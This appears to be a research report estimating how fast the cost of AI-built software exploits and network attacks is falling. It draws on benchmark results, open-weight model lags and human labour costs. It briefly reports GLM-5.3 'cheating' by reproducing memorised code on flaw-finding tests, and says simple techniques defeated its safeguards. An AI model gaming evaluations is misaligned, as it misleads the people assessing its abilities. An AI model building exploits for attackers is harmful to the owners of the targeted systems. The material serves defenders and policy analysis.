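On SCONE-bench, Anthropic's benchmark of smart-contract thefts, the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2% across four generations of Claude models released over about six months of 2025. At that rate, the same number of tokens would produce about 3.4 times as many exploits (1 ÷ 0.298) after six months, and about eleven times as many after a year. But the figure covers only one company's models and an unusual kind of target, and it excludes tokens spent on failed attempts.

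The chance of success can change more abruptly. Mythos Preview built four times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8 from the same flaws, so each would cost a quarter as much if attempts cost the same. The biggest change comes when a model first succeeds at a task, because until then no amount of spending on models had bought a success. No model had completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's two practice networks, until a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*.

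Savings from a higher success rate are limited, because the rate cannot exceed 100%. Quantro's agents already exploited 72% of the disclosed flaws they tried. Perfect reliability would cut the cost per working exploit by at most another 28%, and any further reduction would have to come from using fewer tokens or paying less for them.

### The price of a fixed score

Separate estimates of the three factors come from different models and targets, so multiplying them would be unreliable. Epoch AI measured the total directly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks at different dates. Fixing the score is much like fixing the chance of success, so the savings come from the price per token and the number of tokens used.

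Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) found that the cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Rougher evidence suggests the trend goes back to 2021.

If the cost falls 13-fold in 12 months, it halves about every 3.2 months (12 ÷ log₂(13)). At that rate, the model fees for one of Epoch's Firefox attacks would fall from $1,000 to $100 in about 11 months (12 × log(10) ÷ log(13)), if Firefox got no harder to attack. The $100,000 setup cost may not fall as quickly, because part of it was spent on learning how to do the job.

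Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 75-fold a year when models had just reached it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If the rate slowed steadily between those two figures, a $1,000 task would cost about $27 after one year and $3 after two. If costs instead fell at a constant 13-fold a year, the task would cost $77 after one year and $6 after two. By this reasoning, exploits that models have only just become able to build should get cheaper fastest.

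The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, but not hacking. Even among these, the rate varied from 7-fold a year on some games to 19-fold on some mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year for a fixed level of performance. It also cites earlier work on the cost per correct answer, the closest equivalent to the cost per working exploit. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

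The choice of estimate makes a large difference to an attacker's waiting time:

| Estimate | Fall in a year | Cost halves every | $1,000 becomes $100 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, new scores | 75-fold | 1.9 months | 6 months |
| Roodman and Bye, overall | 13-fold | 3.2 months | 11 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months | 12 to 17 months |
| Roodman and Bye, two years on | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months | 18 months |
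| Zhu, per token | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 54 months |

Zhu's estimate is so much lower partly because it averages over models of every quality, whereas Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest way to reach each score. Another reason is that it tracks the price of tokens, so it misses any saving from a model that finishes the job with fewer of them. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. However, those data use token counts from a single point in time and cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so Zhu concludes that they cannot be used to test Epoch's result.

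The two approaches can give very different results. Zhu's index did not fall from January to July 2026, but CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* calculates that a level of ability costing $1.22 per task in February cost $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop. Both used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and prices models. The 56-fold figure tracks the lowest price at a single level of ability, chosen in hindsight, and Epoch AI had earlier found declines ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level chosen.

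Attackers are more like the buyers in Epoch's method than those in Zhu's, because they need only one model that works and can switch whenever a cheaper one appears. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers are increasingly worried about these cheaper, more efficient models. Still, the 13-fold figure is an average for other kinds of work, and 5-fold would be a reasonable cautious estimate.

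### One browser flaw at three prices

There is much less direct evidence on hacking. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes repeated attempts to find one critical zero-day in Chrome's V8 engine, using publicly available models whose training data did not include the flaw. In May, the best model spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. In July, a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. The dates are approximate, since Xint also puts the failure eight months before the cheapest success.

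The cost fell tenfold, from $43 to $4.24, in about two months. At Epoch's average rate, it would have fallen only to $28. A tenfold drop every two months is hardly believable as a steady trend, because it would make the search a million times cheaper in a year. The drop more likely happened because a new model could detect something that earlier ones missed. The cost of finding other flaws may have dropped sharply at other times, or not at all.

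These results come from a single flaw, which is a very small sample, and Xint sells AI vulnerability scanning, so it benefits when cheap hacking alarms companies. The prices are also only for the best performer among the models Xint tested. The latest round had seven models, and an attacker who didn't know which to choose and paid $4.24 to try each one would spend about $30. The attacker would then know where the flaw was but would still have to build the exploit. The series does show that publicly available models can go from failing to find a flaw to finding it for a few dollars within months, in software that Google defends heavily.

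### Measuring ability in human hours

There are many more data on what models can do than on what it costs. Much of this evidence takes the form of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research non-profit, set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers collect tasks of many lengths, time experts on them or ask for estimates, and then run the model on every task. They fit a curve in which longer tasks have a lower chance of success, such as

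chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h the time horizon, and b a measure of how sharply success drops off. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time at tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and 20% of the time at tasks four times as long.

In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied the method to hacking tasks that take experts from half a second to 25 hours. The best models in mid-2025 had a horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every five months. That work led to a larger study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm. According to *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), Lyptus used seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, with completion times that ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate.

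Lyptus found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours.

The two studies agree on how fast the horizon is growing but not on where it started. Lyptus's trend, traced back from three hours in early 2026, gives a horizon of roughly an hour in mid-2025, ten times what Peters measured. Peters used single-shot tests, which *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists as a limitation of the earlier work. Estimates also depend on which people count as experts. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used times from a hacking competition, and its estimates changed with the number of top teams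 it counted. If every expert were twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Growth rates are therefore more dependable than any single horizon.

AISI uses a stricter standard, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for general software work imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

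Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a faster trend or a single jump, and its tests can no longer show which. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so its time horizon could be slightly or far longer than the tests can measure.

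### Why a longer horizon can cost more

A time horizon measures how much human work a model can replace, regardless of what the model costs to run. *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking* describes an AISI puzzle that required working out the design of an unfamiliar virtual machine and recovering a password. An expert needed about 12 hours, while GPT-5.5 solved it in under 11 minutes for $1.73. Another 12-hour task could easily cost a hundred times as much if it required long searches or many failed attempts.

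Researchers can also lengthen a model's horizon by spending more on each task. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens per task to ten million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, though each attempt could then cost five times as much. On Lyptus's trend, that improvement would otherwise have taken about ten months.

Whether the larger budget lowers the cost of a success depends on how quickly a model's chances fall on longer tasks. Suppose that an attacker wants to complete a 10.5-hour task, every attempt uses its full budget, and repeated attempts are independent. The curve above then gives:

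| Tokens per attempt | Chance of success if b = 1 | Tokens per success | Chance of success if b = 2 | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 23% | 8.8 million | 8% | 25 million |
| 10 million | 50% | 20 million | 50% | 20 million |

If b is 1, many short attempts are cheaper, even though the larger budget gives a much longer horizon. If b is 2, the larger budget is slightly cheaper. On a task that the model already completes half the time, five times the budget can at most double the chance of success, so under these assumptions it can only raise the cost per success. Real agents often stop early when they succeed, which favours larger budgets. Larger budgets also help because a model that failed for lack of time will probably fail again if given the same amount of time.

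Larger token budgets have become more useful as models have improved. In METR's 2025 tests, models did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving long before they reached the limit. AISI caps its horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens because recent models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. It allows up to 100 million on its practice networks, and performance would probably keep improving beyond that. An attacker with $10,000 can therefore get much more out of a current model than many benchmark scores suggest, but each attempt costs more.

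The ExploitGym results show the same pattern in dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol built more exploits than GPT-5.5, but each one cost more. Horizon doubling times help judge when some model will be able to exploit a target, but not how quickly the exploit gets cheaper afterwards.

### Will the fall continue?

Some of today's prices may be too low to last. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argued that investors have allowed AI companies to sell below cost, which would make progress look faster than it was. Subsidies may well distort the current price, but they can't easily explain a 13-fold fall every year. If they were the only cause, a company that began by charging its full costs would be covering more than 99.9% of them after three years. If companies now charge half of what their models cost to run, ending the subsidy would double prices once and set attackers back by 3.2 months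 at Epoch's rate. Open-weight models would probably be less affected, because many companies can host the same model and have less reason to lose money on it.

Memorised answers are a more serious problem for the measurements. Newer models may have seen old benchmark questions, or accounts of old software flaws, in their training data. They would then need fewer tokens and succeed more often without being any better at unfamiliar work. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it roughly halved the estimated fall in price under two of the three statistical treatments.

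For disclosed flaws, however, memorization does help the attacker. A model trained on a description of a flaw in server software can use that knowledge against any server that still has it. Memorization distorts cost estimates when someone uses benchmarks of old flaws to predict the cost of finding new ones. Xint's small test therefore has some value, because it used a flaw outside the training data.

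The cost of chips and electricity limits how cheap any given computation can get. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the equipment lasted five years and ran constantly, each kilowatt-hour of computing would cost about $1, and operating expenses would account for about a tenth of it. Cheaper electricity would barely lower that cost, so most of any reduction must come from cheaper or more efficient chips.

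Roodman and Bye say that AI has been getting cheaper six times as fast as computing power, which implies that computing power becomes only about 1.5 times cheaper each year. If models and the software that runs them stopped improving, a tenfold fall in the cost of an exploit would take more than five years instead of 11 months. Clark summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the price of computing could even rise tenfold or more for a time, as AI systems become able to do the work of top human experts and demand for chips soars. A tenfold rise would cancel about 11 months of progress at Epoch's rate. A $1,000 exploit would then cost $10,000, an ordinary attacker's entire budget, leaving nothing for setup or a second try.

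Attackers may also spend their savings on harder targets. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the most advanced models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning, an important form of training, helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so better results keep requiring more computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly anyway, and that evidence on how such training scales is limited. Both can be right, because someone who always attacks the hardest target AI can manage might pay as much every year, while last year's targets become cheap for everyone else to attack.

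The estimates above also assume that the target stays the same, but software makers are trying to make their products harder to attack. Google (2024) describes how it tries to make whole classes of flaw impossible in Chrome, make the remaining flaws harder to exploit, and limit what an attacker can do with any one of them. If such work made a browser four times as expensive to attack each year while AI became 13 times cheaper, the cost of an exploit would fall only 3.25-fold a year, and a $1,000 exploit would take almost two years to fall to $100. The cost would stop falling if defenders made attacks 13 times as expensive each year.

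Nobody has measured how fast the cost is falling for any browser, and the rate is unlikely to be steady. Mozilla's fix for the second flaw used in Epoch's Firefox attacks may have sharply raised the cost of those attacks in a single day. Old software on a server that nobody updates gets no harder to attack, so attacking it gets cheaper whenever the cost of AI falls.

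## How long before frontier hacking ability reaches models anyone can run?

Falling prices don't help ordinary attackers if only restricted models can do the job, as with Mythos Preview's $2,000 Windows exploits. Attackers then have to wait for a comparable model that anyone can use. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates of the lag for hacking made in 2026 range from about four months to more than eight. They differ partly because open-weight models catch up sooner on some kinds of hacking than on others, and partly because people measure the lag differently.

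### Counting back from a release

The usual way to measure the lag is to count the days between an open-weight model's release and the earlier release of a closed model that was as good. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index of general ability and counting from the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on November 4 with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, was 175 days behind.

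The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by December 3. If a new open-weight leader came out every three months, each two months behind at release, the lag would range from two to five months and average three and a half. Measuring the lag on release day therefore makes open-weight models look closest to the frontier.

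When ability jumps suddenly, the measured lag depends on the rule used. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in early February, a new one scores 80 in early April, and an open-weight model scores 60 at the end of August. The first closed model to reach 60 came out in April, so by Raschka's rule the lag is just under five months. But the open-weight model is closer in ability to the February model, and measuring from that model's release gives almost seven months. Hacking ability jumped like this in April 2026. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

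Luck can also lengthen the measured lag. The first model to pass a given score often does so partly by chance, and benchmarks usually include more closed models than open-weight ones, so an early lucky pass is more likely to come from a closed model. *How far behind are open models?* points out this bias and the difficulty of deciding which date a lag belongs to. The open-weight model DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, but that could be the lag as of when o1-preview came out or as of when R1 caught up. Defenders want to know how long today's best closed model will stay unmatched, but a lag can be measured only for models that have already been matched.

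The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, have the same score on a widely used index of general ability. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai measured 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 32.2% for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which tests how well models build exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine. Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence about how well that model hacks.

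The lag in hacking ability is not consistently longer or shorter than the lag in general ability. Epoch AI puts the general lag since January 2026 at four months, shorter than its estimate for hacking. But in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model was about six months behind in general ability and only four months behind in hacking.

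Public benchmarks can overstate the ability of a model whose developer has trained it on similar material. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and Mythos Preview at 90% on a public test of software repairs, but at 42% and 80% on a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. The private test is harder, which by itself widens the gap between models. Comparing the odds of success roughly adjusts for difficulty, and Mythos Preview's odds were still about 5.5 times GLM-5.2's on the private test, compared with 3 times on the public one. These were software engineering tests, but the same could easily happen with hacking benchmarks.

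### The lag in mid-2026

AISI avoided part of that problem by using its own tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared models on 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding flaws, exploiting them and breaking codes. A technically minded novice could usually solve 18 of the tasks, while eight required ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five months behind.

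AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and attempts a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February, up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models for hacking even at release.

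AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because it can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the skill for one step or lost track of the whole attack. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

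When GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, it caught up with closed models as they were just before they got much better at building exploits, so the match was less alarming than it sounds. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's ExploitBench test, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. AISI warned that a four-month lag behind the February models didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump closed models made in April.

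Kimi K3 got part of the way to frontier hacking ability. The British and American institutes tested it together in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the leading models did so on an average of 20.

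However, Kimi K3 did complete the whole network once in ten attempts, while the best publicly released closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to more than 40%, so it shows that the model can do it but is weak evidence of how often. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it and gets it inside. Real networks may be harder, because The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route through it.

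### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and restricted it to the defenders in Project Glasswing (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. At first, only selected security partners could use the model (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anyone could download it by the end of August, just under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

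Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 further training rather than training a new model from scratch. The training used a larger and more varied set of practice environments, including some that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The score on ExploitBench more than doubled in the two months between the two models' announcements, a larger gain than Z.ai had intended. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. If a few months of extra training can add this much, the lag can shrink quickly without any new breakthrough.

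Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview in September. GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%), according to *GLM-5.3*, a post on a web-hosting company's blog (Blanco, 2026). The difference could easily be chance, because its margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points. That margin would be larger if the attempts included repeated tries at the same flaws. At these rates, an attacker would need about eight attempts per exploit with GLM-5.3 and seven with Mythos Preview.

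Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells closed models that compete with cheap open-weight ones, and it would benefit if customers or governments came to see open-weight models as dangerous. Fasano and colleagues also use the comparison to justify Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But a company gains little by announcing that a free model nearly equals one it had kept for selected users.

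CAISI, which sells no models, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking in its own assessment of September 17. Le Fil IA's machine-written summary adds that CAISI's tests confirmed Anthropic's conclusions. Z.ai's published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 (24.4%) and Kimi K3 (32.2%) almost match the 24% and 32% that UK AISI and CAISI reported, so Z.ai seems to score models much as they do. That makes it reasonable to compare Z.ai's 54.4% for GLM-5.3 with CAISI's 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On these scores, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by about 33 points, and GLM-5.3 trails it by about three.

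By then, closed models had improved. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a newer restricted model from Anthropic. GLM-5.3 did about as well at finding flaws, scoring 84.5% against 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark, but much worse at exploiting them, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench.

Tests of longer attacks show a longer lag. Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multistage attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that closed models began a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. In a separate test of how well the model finds flaws, Irregular found that code reproduced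 from memory had contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorization inflates scores for both kinds of model and doesn't necessarily distort the lag.

Epoch AI's index falls between these results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the end of August, that means between late January and late February, before Mythos Preview. The index combines many benchmarks, while Anthropic's comparison covered one kind of exploit, so the two results are less inconsistent than they look.

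| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI, internal tests | Various | 6 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated company network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, browser exploits | Mythos Preview | Almost 5 months |
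| GLM-5.3 | Barry, index of hacking benchmarks | Best models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular's attack scenarios, from Pogorelec | GPT-5.2 | More than 8 months |

Open-weight models trail the frontier by an estimated five months at building exploits from known flaws, and by seven or eight months at multi-step intrusions. Both estimates rest on very few models, and nearly all the recent evidence comes from one company's releases. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the best open-weight model at the end of August would have been Kimi K3, which could not build a complete exploit for any flaw on ExploitBench.

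### What a head start buys

Restricted access gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use an equally good model. Anthropic restricts access through Glasswing and OpenAI through a programme called Daybreak. For Mythos Preview the head start was just under five months, during which Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install a fix. GLM-5.3's weights came out after a two-week delay, while the median Firefox fix in Anthropic's n-day study took 19 days to reach users. Even if a partner had found a Firefox flaw on the first day of that delay and Mozilla had published a fix the same day, the fix might well not have reached users before the weights came out.

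The head start ends when any capable developer releases the weights of a comparable model, however careful the others are. AISI notes that a developer can't withdraw a model after releasing its weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3.

Several strong closed models were on general sale, and safeguards rather than access lists kept ordinary attackers from using their hacking ability. AISI counts GPT-5.5, released in April, as part of the same jump in ability as Mythos Preview. CAISI scored it higher than Mythos Preview on a set of hacking puzzles but lower on ExploitBench. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones in tests with their safeguards switched off. Safeguards vary a good deal in strength. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against those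 on Claude models. Account theft is another weakness, because the thief gets the approved user's access.

A June 2026 Lawfare column concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on improving security instead. The history of Mythos Preview supports the first claim, if winning means keeping the ability from attackers permanently. But a restriction that delays attackers by five months gives governments and software makers that time to improve security, so the two policies work better together than either would alone.

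Safeguards and restrictions also hinder defenders. When the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in involving OpenAI's models, safeguards on American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai argues that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces", and says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 that it rates critical or high in severity. Defenders outside programmes like Glasswing, such as the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, gain the most from an open release, but they are also likely to be the slowest to fix what they find.

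### The cost of running an open-weight model

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, but few people own a computer that can run it. The model uses only 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token, but all of them must be in memory, which takes 753 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at this level of compression and checked that it did not noticeably worsen the results. Nvidia's H200, one of the data-centre chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Six would hold the model with some room to work, and servers usually have eight. The largest gaming cards have 32 gigabytes, so just storing the model would take 24 of them.

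Someone with $10,000 could rent such a server but not buy one. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, eight cost $24 an hour, so a 48-hour attempt at an exploit would cost $1,152, and $10,000 would pay for about 17 days. Renting the server for a single attempt is poor value because it could handle many at once, and the attacker would also have to set up the model and keep it running. But no AI company would see the requests, and the attacker could use one of the unrestricted versions of GLM-5.3 that Le Fil IA reports are already circulating online.

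Paying a company by the token to run the model is easier than running it yourself, and usually cheaper. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million tokens of new input, $0.26 for input the model has already processed, and $4.40 for output. Agents mostly reread their own earlier work, so most of their tokens are billed at the $0.26 rate. If 90% of the tokens in a 100-million-token attack are reread, 8% are new input and 2% are output, the attack costs about $43, and $10,000 would pay for about 230 such attacks.

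That invented mix gives a result close to AISI's own estimate of $46 for a run of the same length with GLM-5.2. The same run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
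| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

For the same number of tokens on the network, GLM-5.2 was only 1.8 times cheaper than Opus 4.6, so it probably used fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 on these tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 by the same measure, which suggests that it used more tokens than Opus 4.5. The table uses the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. The table also covers only tasks that both models always solved, so it doesn't show how costs compare on harder work, such as the later steps of The Last Ones.

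Taking over a whole network with Kimi K3 might cost about $880, though this very rough estimate rests on a single success. Kimi K3 costs about 1.9 times as much as GLM-5.2 on general tasks, which would put a run at around $88, and the estimate assumes one run in ten succeeds. The success rate is so uncertain that the true average could be $200 or tens of thousands of dollars, and the attacker would still have to get into the network first. Even so, an ordinary attacker could afford more than a hundred runs.

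Smaller models need less hardware. Z.ai has also released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, three H200s could hold it. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 160 gigabytes. That would fill five large gaming cards, leaving none of the extra memory the model needs while running. A determined hobbyist could put together enough cards to run it, but an ordinary home computer has far too little memory.

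In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If the same were true for hacking, a model running on a home computer could match Mythos Preview by about April 2027. It might take longer, because during a long attack the computer needs memory for the agent's notes and results as well as for the model. Attackers willing to rent computing power don't have to wait, and have been able to use GLM-5.3 since August 2026.

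## What do people charge for the same work?

Before AI agents could build exploits, anyone who wanted a new one had to make it, hire somebody to make it, or buy one that somebody else had already made. In the mid-2010s, the labour behind a typical zero-day exploit cost about $30,000, and governments usually paid $50,000 to $100,000 for the finished product. Brokers have since advertised millions of dollars for the best attacks on phones. An exploit that costs $1,000 in model fees is cheaper than any of these, but only the labour cost is even loosely comparable, because the other figures are prices for finished exploits.

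### Three weeks of skilled work

The best data on how long people take come from a professional exploit-development group that RAND calls BUSBY. The group shared records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) calculated how long 159 of them took to build. The median time from finding the flaw to having a fully working exploit was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, one in ten took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955 days.

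If a developer charges $150 an hour and works eight hours a day, the median exploit costs

22 × 8 × $150 = $26,400

or about 26 times the model fees for one of Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox. That sum treats every day as a working day, though, and Ablon and Bogart counted calendar days. They convert the 22 days to 15.7 working days, which lowers the cost to about $18,900. Nor did the developers necessarily spend all that time on the exploit. Someone who got stuck might put a flaw aside for months, until a customer asked for it.

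Other adjustments raise the cost. The average matters more than the median, because somebody has to pay for the slow jobs too. The numbers of fast and slow jobs in BUSBY's records imply an average of roughly 45 days or more, and 45 days would cost nearly $39,000. The 22 days also leave out the search for the flaw, which developers told the researchers took about a month on average.

Ablon and Bogart's own estimate includes that month. They assume a salary of $150,000 plus 40% for the employer's other costs, or about $805 per working day. At that rate, 37.2 working days of searching and building cost about $29,900. The estimate still leaves out failed searches and abandoned exploits, whereas Epoch's $1,000 covers a good deal of trial and error.

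BUSBY's developers also had to find flaws themselves, while Epoch's model could start from Mozilla's published fixes. But a complete modern browser is probably harder to attack than most of BUSBY's targets were. Of the 127 exploits that Ablon and Bogart classified, 39% worked only for an attacker who already had access to the machine, and fewer than 10% attacked programs on a user's computer, the group that includes browsers. The closest AI equivalent to many of BUSBY's exploits is therefore the kind of Windows exploit that Mythos Preview built for $2,000, although that model also started from published fixes.

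Setup costs affect the comparison most. Epoch's six Firefox attacks cost about $17,000 each when all its spending on Firefox is counted, close to the $18,900 for a human developer's building time. RAND's labour estimate leaves out human developers' own setup costs, which are years of training and reusable parts from earlier exploits. But each further exploit from a human team still costs weeks of salary, while one from a finished AI setup costs about $1,000, as long as the target gets no harder.

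Attacks on whole networks are simpler to compare because security testers bill by the hour. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) ran AI agents on a practice company network of five machines. Opus 4.8, working in an open-source harness, found 31 weaknesses for $112.40. Dos Santos estimates that a junior tester would need 8 to 16 hours to do the same. At $150 an hour, that would cost $1,200 to $2,400, or 11 to 21 times as much.

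The human figure is a guess, since nobody timed a tester on this network, and dos Santos describes the comparison as illustrative. The network's designers had filled it with weaknesses, and the agent started with a valid login, so both the AI and a person would probably need longer on a real network. Part of a tester's fee also pays for judgment and for advice on fixing the problems, which an attacker doesn't need. Without the harness, the same model cost $148.60 to run and found only 18 weaknesses, so each one cost more than twice as much.

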